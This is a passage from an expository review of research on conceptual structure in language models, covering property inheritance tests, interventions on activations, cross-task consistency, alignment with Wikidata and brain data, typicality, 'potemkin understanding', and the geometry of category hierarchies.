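| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 59.2 |
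| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug / dax can fly. | 47.2 |

No text states what wugs can do, so the model can't recall the answer and has to infer it from the prompt's definition of a wug. But "wug" comes from a well-known experiment on children's language, where it names a birdlike creature, and Wikipedia mentions it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with newly generated words, and the models made the same choice 80 percent of the time.

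Invented words prevent a model from recalling the whole sentence, but "robin" still comes shortly before "fly", and a model could pass by linking those two words while ignoring the wug. The distractor removes this shortcut. Both versions of the sentence now contain "robin" and "penguin", and they differ only in whether the wug or the dax can fly. To choose correctly, a model has to keep track of which invented word is paired with which animal.

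Most of the models could not do this reliably. The models averaged 53.2 percent over the two versions, one with the distractor first and one with it in between. Always giving the property to the most recently introduced word would average 50 percent, because it would get every item right in the first version and every item wrong in the second.

Ignorance about animals doesn't explain most of the failures. The published figures imply that on pairs the models got right for the known animals, they scored roughly 82 percent with an invented word alone, 61 percent with the distractor first and 49 percent with it in between. Larger GPT-style models preferred the most recent word more strongly, and GPT-J fell to 26.2 points below chance. Versions of GPT-3 up to the largest, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a smaller set. The researchers tested only models, so it is unknown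 whether the distractor would mislead people.

They also suspected that a few solved examples might help. Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, tested this on 12 models, most of them newer, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The models were still at chance on average without examples, but with up to six examples and an instruction, many did about as well on invented words as on the animals themselves.

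Examples let a model copy the position of the right answer. The researchers therefore gave examples in which the right word always came first, or always came last, and tested half the items with the opposite order. Most models coped when they had to score the property phrase, as in the original test. When the prompt instead asked which of the two had a flat tail, several of them, including GPT-2 and the smaller Llama 2, largely chose by position. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and four models with extra training in following instructions stayed well above chance on both versions, although one of those four tended to name whichever word came first. The original zero-shot scores therefore underestimated the better of these models, but neither study covers any model larger than GPT-3 or later than 2024.

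### "Daxable" dogs and corgis

COMPS attaches real properties to an invented category. Rodriguez and colleagues instead attached an invented property to real categories, with prompts such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The model can't have learned from text which things are daxable, and the word has no obvious association with any of them, so the answer has to depend on how the model relates dogs to corgis.

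Someone who knows only that a wug is a robin knows no features of wugs to compare with anything, much like the students who had memorized that HOBNIKs are FACNERs. Dogs and corgis can be related through either a taxonomy or a comparison of their features, so the two tests can show different things.

The categories come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object that psychologists use. The researchers extracted 2,016 pairs of a general category and a member, covering 44 general categories. They then added an equal number of pairs with non-members. Half of these used the most similar things outside the category and half the least similar, so "bird" was paired with bees and gazelles as well as cabinets. This gave 4,032 pairs for each of two measures of similarity. One measure uses vectors that another language model computed for each word sense. The other, SPoSE, uses vectors fitted to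 people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

The models were Gemma 2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, all trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

P(Yes) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs where this figure is above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member. A model that ignored membership would score about 0.5.

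| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word senses | Taxonomic sensitivity, SPoSE | Correlation with similarity, word senses | Correlation with similarity, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

When the researchers changed the property between the premise and the question, asking whether birds being daxable means that robins "have feps", the models preferred "no" 83 to 98 percent of the time. This suggests they were not simply answering yes whenever the nouns matched.

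The correlations make similarity look more important than it was. On average, members resemble their category more than non-members do, partly because the researchers deliberately included very dissimilar non-members. In the SPoSE pairs held out for a later experiment, membership and similarity predicted the same answer for 671 of 1,018. If the dissimilar non-members make up the least similar quarter of all pairs, a model that used only membership would still show a correlation of roughly 0.4 with SPoSE and 0.25 with the word-sense measure. The SPoSE correlations are clearly higher than that, but membership alone could explain Gemma 2B's 0.26 on word senses.

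Crossing membership with similarity gives better evidence, because it includes the pairs where they conflict. These examples are from the larger Gemma.

| | General category | Other category | Similarity | P(Yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, high similarity (SPoSE) | garden tool | shovel | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Member, low similarity (SPoSE) | garden tool | hose | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Non-member, high similarity (SPoSE) | garden tool | spear | 0.81 | 0.55 |
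| Non-member, low similarity (SPoSE) | garden tool | ham | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Member, high similarity (word senses) | sea animal | whale | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Member, low similarity (word senses) | sea animal | coral | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Non-member, high similarity (word senses) | sea animal | aquarium | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Non-member, low similarity (word senses) | sea animal | rack | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Gemma's answers suggest that both similarity and category membership matter. Similarity alone would make spears more likely than hoses to share a property with garden tools, while membership alone would make hoses as likely as shovels to share it and spears no more likely than ham. On average, all four models also ranked similar items above dissimilar ones, both among members and among non-members. Members mostly averaged above 0.5 even when they were dissimilar, while similar non-members rarely did. The exception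 was Llama, which on average preferred "yes" for similar non-members on the SPoSE pairs.

Dissimilar members may also score lower because their membership is in doubt. A shovel is plainly a garden tool, but a hose is arguably garden equipment, and not everyone thinks of coral as an animal. Sloman's participants had agreed that an item belonged to a category before they declined to infer that it shared the category's property. Rodriguez and colleagues report no such check on the models, so Gemma's score of 0.76 for hoses may partly reflect uncertainty about whether a hose is a garden tool.

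### Swapping one part of an activation

Both membership and similarity affect the answers, but a model could still represent them separately and combine them only at the end. To test this, Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Unlike a linear probe, this method tests whether changing a piece of information in the activations changes the answer.

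1. State a hypothesis about the steps behind the answer. Here, the model first works out whether B is a kind of A, and then says yes if it is and the properties match.

2. Choose a place to look, meaning a layer and a word in the prompt, such as the last piece of the second noun.

3. Run the model on two prompts and record the activation at that place in each. One prompt, called the base, might ask about birds and orchids, for which the answer is no. The other, called the source, might ask about dogs and corgis, for which it is yes.

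4. Replace one part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

5. Check the answer. If the replaced part carried "B is a kind of A", the model should now say that orchids are daxable.

The part in question is a subspace, a set of directions within the vector. A model may spread one piece of information over many of the vector's numbers, so copying individual numbers would not isolate it. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and their sum stood for membership. With a base of (3, 1) and a source of (5, 7), the method would keep the base's difference, 2, and take over the source's sum, 12. The new activation would be (7, 5). In general,

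**h**_new = **h**_base + P(**h**_source − **h**_base)

where P keeps only what lies in the chosen subspace. Everything outside it, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats as a separate subspace for whatever the hypothesis leaves out, stays as it was.

Nobody knows the right subspace in advance, so the method starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it over many pairs of prompts until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how large the subspace should be. They trained it on 3,000 prompts and tested it on others. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score would mean every such swap has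 the same effect in the network as in the hypothesis.

Because the method involves training, it could find an effect that has little to do with the model. The same worry led Hewitt and Liang to their control tasks. The researchers tested this by training the method to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no", and the scores were always lower.

Swaps at the first noun had little effect. These models process text from left to right, so at "birds" they have not yet reached the noun to compare it with. Swaps at the end of the second noun worked well around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma. Swaps at the best locations scored between 0.80 and 0.90, close to the rate at which the models themselves followed the taxonomy.

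This is fairly good evidence that the subspace carries a relation between the two nouns. In the 2023 paper that introduced the method, an apparent representation of entailment between words turned out to consist of representations of the individual words. The same could have happened here, but the researchers paired prompts at random, so the source prompt usually concerned a different general category. If the swap had carried over only "corgis", the model would in effect have been asked whether corgis are daxable because birds are, and it should have answered no.

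To separate membership from similarity, the researchers first trained the method only on pairs where the two agree. For garden tools, these included shovels and ham but not hoses or spears. A subspace that tracked either membership or similarity would do equally well on these pairs. The researchers then tested the swaps on the conflicting pairs, and the scores dropped in every model and at every place. So when the training pairs fit both, the method found a subspace that relied on similarity.

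That might only show that similarity is easier to find. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained the method on all four kinds of pair, where only membership always gives the right answer, and again tested it on the conflicting pairs.

| Best score for the swaps | Word senses, all pairs | Word senses, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, all pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
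| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Although the setup now favored a subspace for membership alone, the best one the method found still did worse where similarity conflicted with membership. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore call membership and similarity "fundamentally entangled" in the models.

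"Fundamentally" is stronger than the table supports. The hypothesis predicts "no" for garden tools and spears, but Gemma's own answer leans towards yes, so a swap that faithfully carries that yes into another prompt counts as a failure. Some of the drop therefore reflects the models' higher error rate on conflicting pairs, which was already clear from their answers. Testing only prompts that the model had answered correctly would have removed this part. The drop is also much smaller for word senses, at 3 to 5 points, than for SPoSE, at 17 to 18, so how entangled the two appear depends on how similarity is defined.

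The researchers did filter the prompts in this way when they tested the direction of inheritance, which closeness between vectors cannot represent. When they reversed the nouns and asked whether birds are daxable because robins are, the models often still said yes. The smaller Gemma switched from yes to no for only 24 percent of member pairs, and the larger for 49 percent. Answering yes can be reasonable here, since people also generalize from examples. This is a form of property induction, which *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies in models trained on an invented taxonomy. The answers also depended on the wording, and with another prompt the smaller Gemma switched for 55 percent of pairs.

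Direction mattered more inside the models. The researchers took swaps at the second noun that had turned a no into a yes, reversed the nouns in both prompts and tried again. The swap still produced a yes 71 to 77 percent of the time in the smaller Gemma, but only 7 to 8 percent in the larger one and 6 to 16 percent in Llama. A subspace that encoded only how close the nouns are should work about equally well in both directions, so in the larger Gemma and Llama it seems to encode something more like "is a kind of". But a swap might also fail in reverse simply because the general and specific nouns have changed places.

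### Whether following similarity is a mistake

People also let similarity affect inheritance, but they are wrong to do so. If all electronic equipment contains germanium, then stereos do too, yet Sloman's participants doubted it. Sloman found the same error even when the statement unambiguously covered every member of the category.

However, the prompts about daxable things left out the word "all". "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement, like "Birds can fly". In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested how much this matters by repeating an experiment on adults and children aged four and up. People most readily extended a new property to a particular bear after hearing that all bears have it, less readily after "bears" and least after "some bears". The researchers gave the same task to models that accept images. Only two of the ten candidates reliably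 passed preliminary tests of whether they could recognize animals and understand "all" and "some", and both showed the same order as people.

If a generic statement allows exceptions, they are most likely to be unusual members of the category. A model that is more confident that robins are daxable than that penguins are, after the prompt "birds are daxable", may therefore be interpreting the sentence correctly. The same difference would be an error if the prompt were "all birds are daxable". Adding "all" to the prompts of Rodriguez and colleagues would show whether these models make that error.

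Similarity is also a sensible guide when the property is familiar. An anatomical feature of bears is more likely to occur in whales, which are also mammals, than in eagles. Eagles may share a way of hunting with tigers, although the two are not closely related. The word "daxable" doesn't indicate whether the property concerns anatomy or behavior, so overall resemblance is a reasonable basis for a model's guess.

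A preference for "yes" on non-members such as spears is harder to defend, because a property of garden tools implies nothing about spears. There is no human result to compare this with, because Sloman's experiments did not include categories outside the one in the premise. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people may use membership to decide whether a property carries over, and similarity to decide how confident to be. The models' average answers, except Llama's, roughly fit this description.

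The researchers also criticize earlier tests, including COMPS, for assuming that inheritance should follow taxonomy alone. This criticism does little to undermine the distractor results. COMPS tests real properties with known answers, and under any reading, "can fly" is no truer of a dax that is a penguin than of a wug that is a robin. The models went wrong there because of the order of the sentences, which is unrelated to how similar the animals are.

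## Comparing models' concepts with people's across tasks

Most of the tests so far ask a model one kind of question. If a model's answers depend on a single conceptual structure, they should reflect that structure whatever the question is. A model that gives turtles and tortoises nearly the same features should also rate the two as very similar, and should choose "tortoise" over "spanner" as closer in meaning to "turtle". Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* by giving people and language models the same three tasks.

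### Three tasks and thirty words

The items were 15 tools, such as a hammer, an anvil and an oilcan, and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as a gecko, a caiman and a toad. Psychologists have long used all three tasks to estimate how people organize concepts.

| Task | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | About 1,000 Belgians listed features of everyday things, and four raters judged which features apply to which items | Listed 580 features, then answered yes or no for every feature and item |
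| Triplets | 18 Americans chose which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, 200 times each | Made the same 3,600 choices |
| Ratings | 10 Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7 | Rated the same pairs |

Each task produces a map, in which the 30 items are points in three-dimensional space and similar items lie close together. For the features task, similarity depends on how much the lists overlap. If a turtle and a tortoise have 40 features each and share 30, their similarity is 30/40, or 0.75. For the triplets task, an algorithm moves the points until the distances fit the choices as well as possible. Ratings measure similarity directly.

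The researchers compared pairs of maps using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit the other as closely as possible. The result is the percentage of the variation in one map's distances that the other accounts for.

| Variation accounted for (%) | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's features | – | 96 | 84 |
| People's triplets | 96 | – | 72 |
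| GPT-3's features | 89 | 78 | 89 |
| GPT-3's triplets | 82 | 80 | 69 |
| GPT-3's ratings | 32 | 14 | 51 |

People's maps agreed well with one another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers and the other data came from Americans years later. GPT-3's feature and triplet maps also matched people's, and its feature map fit people's ratings slightly better than people's own feature map did. But GPT-3's ratings fit poorly with all the other maps, including its own. They accounted for less than half of the variation in its feature and triplet maps, which shared 72 percent of their variation with each other.

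Suresh and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 may have no stable "core" of concepts behind its behavior. They point out that a transformer, the type of network all these models use, computes each word's vector from the surrounding text, so it could organize concepts differently depending on the prompt.

Most of the evidence for this comes from the ratings. Without them, the only comparison left is how well features and triplets agreed, which was 72 percent for GPT-3 and 96 percent for people. That is a real difference, but people's triplets and ratings also agreed 72 percent.

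### Other explanations for the disagreement

The ratings task may be a bad way to question a model. A triplet has only two possible answers, while a rating requires deciding how to use a seven-point scale. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) notes that even people use such scales differently from one another, which is one reason researchers have turned to triplets. A person who rates 435 pairs in a row can settle on a way to use the scale, but GPT-3 apparently received each pair in a separate prompt. If inconsistent use of the scale is the explanation, GPT-3 may have had a consistent structure but failed to turn it into numbers.

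The comparison also favors people because their maps pool many individuals. Averaging ten people's ratings cancels out much of the individual noise, and GPT-3's ratings were not averaged this way. The effect may be small, since Suresh and colleagues report a reliability of 0.98 among the raters. Still, the study shows that groups of people are consistent across tasks, and a single person might be less so.

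The choice of items matters too. The researchers drew the triplets at random, so in about 52 percent of them, only one option was of the same kind as the target, as with a shovel, an alligator and a spanner. In another 26 percent, neither option was, as when the target was an anvil and the options were a caiman and a tortoise. A map that only separated tools from reptiles, and guessed on the remaining triplets, would predict about 76 percent of choices. People's triplet map predicted 75 percent of the choices held back for testing, and GPT-3's predicted 78 percent.

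This calculation is not in the paper, but it fits the authors' remark that people's maps show little structure within each kind. Much of the 96 percent agreement between people's features and triplets may therefore come only from both tasks separating tools from reptiles. Thirty items of a single kind would be a harder test for both people and models.

Model size might also explain part of the incoherence. Suresh and colleagues gave the triplets and ratings to two smaller models, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2, which made cruder errors. Both chose "alligator" over "spanner" as closer to "shovel", and FLAN-T5's ratings did not separate tools from reptiles. A model much better than GPT-3 might therefore be consistent across tasks. Asking models to reason step by step brought their maps closer to people's, but it made only some models more consistent, and none nearly as consistent as people.

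A different test of consistency gives less reason to think that larger models do better. Shani and colleagues took properties that a model had accepted for a general category, such as footwear, and asked whether they held for an everyday thing in that category, such as shoes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered yes 73 percent of the time. For narrower categories, such as sandals, both answered yes 85 percent of the time if they had accepted the property for shoes. The answers were evidently somewhat consistent, but GPT-4's were no more consistent than GPT-3.5's. Some of the "no" answers may have been correct, since many of the properties allow exceptions.

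Nobody seems to have repeated the three-task experiment on newer models. The closest later study, *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), compared eight models' activations with their answers on two tasks, using 5,000 words and more than 17.5 million trials. In one task, the models chose the more similar word, and in the other they gave free associations. The word similarities implied by the choices matched those in the activations much better than the ones implied by the associations did. The similarities from the choices also helped predict the similarities between words that the researchers had held back.

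This suggests that two tasks can disagree because one of them poorly reflects the model's internal structure. But free association is meant to measure which words bring others to mind, not which things are similar. "Dog" brings "bone" to mind, though dogs don't resemble bones. Ratings and triplets are both meant to measure similarity, so a disagreement between them is harder to explain by a difference in what they measure.

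Another explanation is that people have handled hammers and seen lizards, which gives them a stable reference that a model trained on text lacks. Suresh and colleagues say the difference should therefore not be surprising. But missing experience would more naturally explain why a model's answers differ from people's than why its answers are inconsistent across tasks. Someone who had only read about geckos might have odd ideas about them but express the same ideas in all three tasks.

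### Why matching people is not the same as being consistent

It might seem that a model that matches people on every task must also be consistent, since people are. This follows only if the match is nearly perfect. If two maps have correlations a and b with people's map, the correlation between the two can be as low as

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose each map accounts for 80 percent of the variation in people's map, so that a² and b² are both 0.8. The lowest possible correlation between the two maps is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they may share only 36 percent of their variation. This happens when their errors go in opposite directions, for instance if snakes are too close to lizards in one map and too far away in the other.

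A model can also be consistent without matching people. If it treated whales as fish when listing features, choosing between words and rating pairs, the maps of its concepts from the three tasks could match each other perfectly but all differ from people's.

A researcher who wants to predict people's ratings on one task only needs a model that closely matches people on that task. But anyone who uses a model's answer to one question to judge how it will answer others needs the model to be consistent across questions. The study of sensory and motor ratings measured only the match with people, while the test in which BERT classified "car" correctly but not "cars" measured consistency.

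### Aligning words with Wikidata

Studies that report human-like concepts in language models have mostly measured how well the models' concepts match people's. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared models with Wikidata rather than with people's judgments, on the grounds that Wikidata records what people collectively know.

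They used existing algorithms that give each item in Wikidata a vector and place linked items near each other. Each of 20,000 common English words then had one vector from a language model and one from Wikidata. Using 16,000 of the words, they found the rotation and scaling that best turned the model's vectors into Wikidata's, which is again Procrustes analysis. They applied the same transformation to the other 4,000 words and checked whether each landed near its own Wikidata vector. A word counted as a hit if that vector was among the 50 nearest of the 4,000, which would happen by chance 1.25 percent of the time.

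| Hits (%) by method of making Wikidata vectors | BigGraph | ComplEx | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 23.9 | 39.3 | 50.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 20.3 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 12.6 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 27.6 | 47.8 | 65.1 |

The table shows the largest model from each of four families, out of 21 models. Within a family, larger models generally did better, and Christiansen and colleagues conclude that models converge on a human-like organization as they grow. But the smallest model in the table did about as well as OPT and much better than Pythia, both about 60 times its size, so how a model was trained apparently matters at least as much as its size.

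Words with several meanings were harder to place. With the TransE vectors, ada-002 correctly placed 81 percent of words with one meaning and 68 percent of words with four or more. One would expect this if each word gets a single vector, because one vector for "bat" can't be near both birds and baseball.

The results show that a model can learn a good deal from text alone about which things Wikidata links. Christiansen and colleagues go further and say the results settle the debate about whether language models understand language. A hit is too loose a measure for that, since a model could place "otter" among the 50 nearest words just by grouping animals together. Wikidata also contains both facts and categories, and we can't tell which of the two the alignment depends on. The paper's workshop version has a more cautious title, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept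 organization*.

### From a description to a concept

A word's vector is also an odd place to look for a concept, because a word can stand for several concepts and a concept can be described in many ways. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead showed a model a few descriptions, each paired with a word, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it produce the word. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) had already used this task, known as a reverse dictionary, to probe for concepts.

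The main model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and the concepts were the kinds of object in the THINGS database. Llama produced the right word for a description 79.5 percent of the time when given one example pair, and 89.5 percent when given 24. The researchers also added an example that paired the description in question with a wrong label, such as a random string. Llama repeated the wrong label when that was the only example, but it gave the right word increasingly often as they added correct examples of other concepts, so it was not just copying.

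For each description, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it produced the word. They then calculated the similarity between the vectors for every pair of concepts, and compared the resulting tables across different sets of examples. The table for one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table for 120 examples, and the table for 24 examples had a correlation of 0.97. With enough examples in the prompt, the relations between concepts therefore hardly depended on which examples were used.

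Xu and colleagues found this stable structure by changing the examples within one task, whereas Suresh and colleagues looked for a stable core across different tasks and didn't find one. Both findings can hold, because a structure can be stable within the reverse dictionary task without affecting the model's answers in other tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

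They also compared Llama's vectors with people's judgments. The table includes two older methods that give each word, or each sense of a word, a fixed vector.

| Task | Llama 3 | Word-sense vectors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings (correlation with people) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three (% agreement) | 52.4 | 49.7 | 43.5 |
| Sorting into 23 categories (% right) | 90.6 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

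The similarity ratings come from a collection designed to separate similarity from association, so "coffee" and "cup", which are associated but not similar, should score low. The large gap on this task is good evidence that Llama's vectors reflect more than association. On the odd-one-out task, where people saw pictures, guessing would score 33.3 percent, and the ceiling, based on how often people agree with each other, is about 67.7 percent. Llama scored a little more than halfway between the two. It did worst when people's choices depended on color or texture, as one would expect from reporting bias.

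The comparison in the last row favors Llama, which was given the definition, while the older methods were given only the word. Dictionary definitions usually name a category, as in "a small wading bird with a long bill", so some of Llama's advantage in sorting probably comes from having the category in its input.

The researchers also tested finer distinctions than categories, using people's ratings of things on a particular feature, such as how large or dangerous various animals are. The ratings covered 52 combinations of category and feature. The researchers gave Llama the two extremes as examples, such as an ant and a whale for size, and measured where each item's vector fell between them. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

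Finally, Xu and colleagues used the vectors to predict brain activity. Three people had their brains scanned while they looked at pictures of 720 kinds of object. For each small region of the brain, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicted its response to an object from Llama's vector for that object, then tested the model on other objects. The models predicted responses better than chance across much of the visual cortex, especially in areas that respond to particular kinds of thing, such as faces or places. Vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices explained much of the same activity and predicted it better in areas that process simpler visual features.

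Surprisingly, a model trained on text can predict brain responses to pictures. But the brain data add little evidence about finer conceptual structure, because almost any set of vectors that separates broad kinds well will fit areas that distinguish faces from places. The data also can't show whether the model's answers are consistent across tasks, since the vectors all come from one task.

### Clear categories, weak typicality

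In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied finer structure within categories. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychological studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

The researchers extracted vectors for the items from over 40 models and grouped them with the k-means algorithm, without giving it the categories. They compared these groups with people's categories on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. With vectors from each model's best layer, the score averaged about 0.55. BERT-large scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size, and even word2vec came close to recent models. Recovering broad categories therefore doesn't require a very sophisticated model, as word2vec's success at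 choosing hypernyms also suggested.

Agreement on typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name and compared the result with people's ratings. Using the vectors at the models' input, before context has any effect, the correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most GPT-style models. The correlations were generally even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

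This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' finding that Llama's vectors track people's ratings of size and danger. The results probably differ because the researchers obtained the vectors differently. Xu and colleagues used examples to direct the model to one feature at a time, while Shani and colleagues measured how close "robin" was to "bird" overall. Fine distinctions may be present in the activations but only become apparent when a prompt calls for them. A model's judgments about robins and penguins could therefore be more like people's than the vectors suggest.

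Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently people and models group things, with a measure that combines two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how many bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. Picking out one of eight animals takes three bits. If the animals form two groups of four, picking out one animal within a known group takes two bits, so the complexity is one bit. It would be zero with a single group and three with eight groups of one. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the center of its group. Merging groups lowers complexity but raises distortion. The weight given to distortion is β, which the researchers set to 1, and a lower L means a better balance between the two.

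The groups derived from models had lower L than people's categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues infer that models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories in exchange for richer meaning.

The measure can't support that strong a conclusion. K-means chooses groups that keep items close to their group's center, which is what low distortion means. People never saw the vectors, so their categories would almost certainly do worse on this measure, however efficient they are by other standards. The total also adds bits to squared distances, so doubling every vector would quadruple the distortion and could change the balance between bits and distortion without changing any concept. L also did not predict models' scores on a standard knowledge test. The study's findings on categories and typicality don't depend on this measure and are more solid.

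### Defining a concept and applying it

All of these comparisons concern similarity. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) instead compares what models say about a concept with how they use it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then completes a line of such a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it recognizes that the word doesn't rhyme.

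The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. Each concept has a defining rule, unlike concepts such as bird or tool. The models first defined each concept, then judged whether examples fit it, produced their own examples, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit.

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The next table shows their error rates on concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rates in the first and last columns so that random guessing gives a score of 1, but the table here shows percentages without this doubling.

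| Errors (%) | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples | Contradicting its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the combination of a correct definition and a wrong application "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend. They argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If models can fail in ways that people don't, correct answers to those questions don't guarantee that they can apply the concept.

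The argument assumes that people who can define these concepts can also use them, but the researchers did not test people on the tasks. They only show examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would supposedly not make. This is convincing for the rhyme, but many people could describe a Shakespearean sonnet without being able to write one. Some of the labels are also disputable, such as whether a post on an internet forum shows a particular psychological bias. The error rates are therefore good evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept is a poor guide to whether it can use the concept, but weaker evidence that models differ from people in this respect.

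A second test used questions from a standard exam. When a model got a question right, it wrote related questions, answered them and then graded its answers. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers for comparison. About 31 percent of the grades were not what they should have been. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked the answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also overlook its own errors. But the 31 percent includes any slip in working out or grading an answer, even if the model understood the concept.

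The last column of the table distinguishes consistency from correctness. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, almost never contradicted its own examples but failed more than half of the editing tasks. Claude made the fewest errors in producing and editing examples but contradicted itself nearly a third of the time.

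## Category hierarchies in models' internal representations

Closeness between vectors can't show which of two categories is more general, so researchers looking for hierarchies inside models have turned to directions. In word2vec, the direction from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the direction from "king" to "queen", so it can represent the difference between male and female. The linear representation hypothesis extends this observation to the idea that concepts in general correspond to directions in a language model's vector space.

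*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a testable definition of when a direction represents a concept. Adding the direction to the model's final activation must make words with that concept more probable without affecting unrelated concepts. For example, adding the male-to-female direction should make "queen" more probable relative to "king", but it shouldn't make French words more probable relative to English ones. Linear probes rely on the same idea, since the weights a probe learns also form a direction.

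### "Bird" as "animal" plus a refinement

The concept "animal" has no natural opposite, so the difference between two words' representations can't define it the way "male" and "female" can define gender. A direction for "animal" also must not change the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. If adding it made birds more probable relative to mammals, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird".

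A model's last step shows what this condition requires. Each word has an output vector, which is its row in the matrix W from the softmax formula. The word's score depends on the dot product of that vector with the final activation, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If we add a vector to the activation, each word's score rises by the dot product of the added vector and the word's output vector. So "animal" leaves birds and mammals even only if every animal word has the same dot product with it. Park and colleagues use this shared value to give the direction a length, which makes it possible to add and subtract concepts. They then prove that, in this ideal case,

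**ℓ**_animal · (**ℓ**_bird − **ℓ**_animal) = 0

where **ℓ** is the vector for a concept. A dot product of zero means that two vectors are perpendicular. The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it.

In a two-dimensional example, let "animal" be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1), and let the output vectors be (2, 1) for "owl", (2, −1) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "chair". Adding "animal" to the activation raises the scores of "owl" and "dog" by 4 each and leaves the score of "chair" unchanged. Adding the difference between "bird" and "mammal", (0, 2), raises "owl" by 2, lowers "dog" by 2 and leaves "chair" unchanged.

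The same holds further up a concept chain, where the step from "organism" to "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "bird". In the ideal case, a penguin is exactly as much a bird as a robin is, so the ideal doesn't capture the differences in typicality that people report. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to only approximate this ideal, with the members of a category scattered narrowly around a shared value.

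### The test on WordNet

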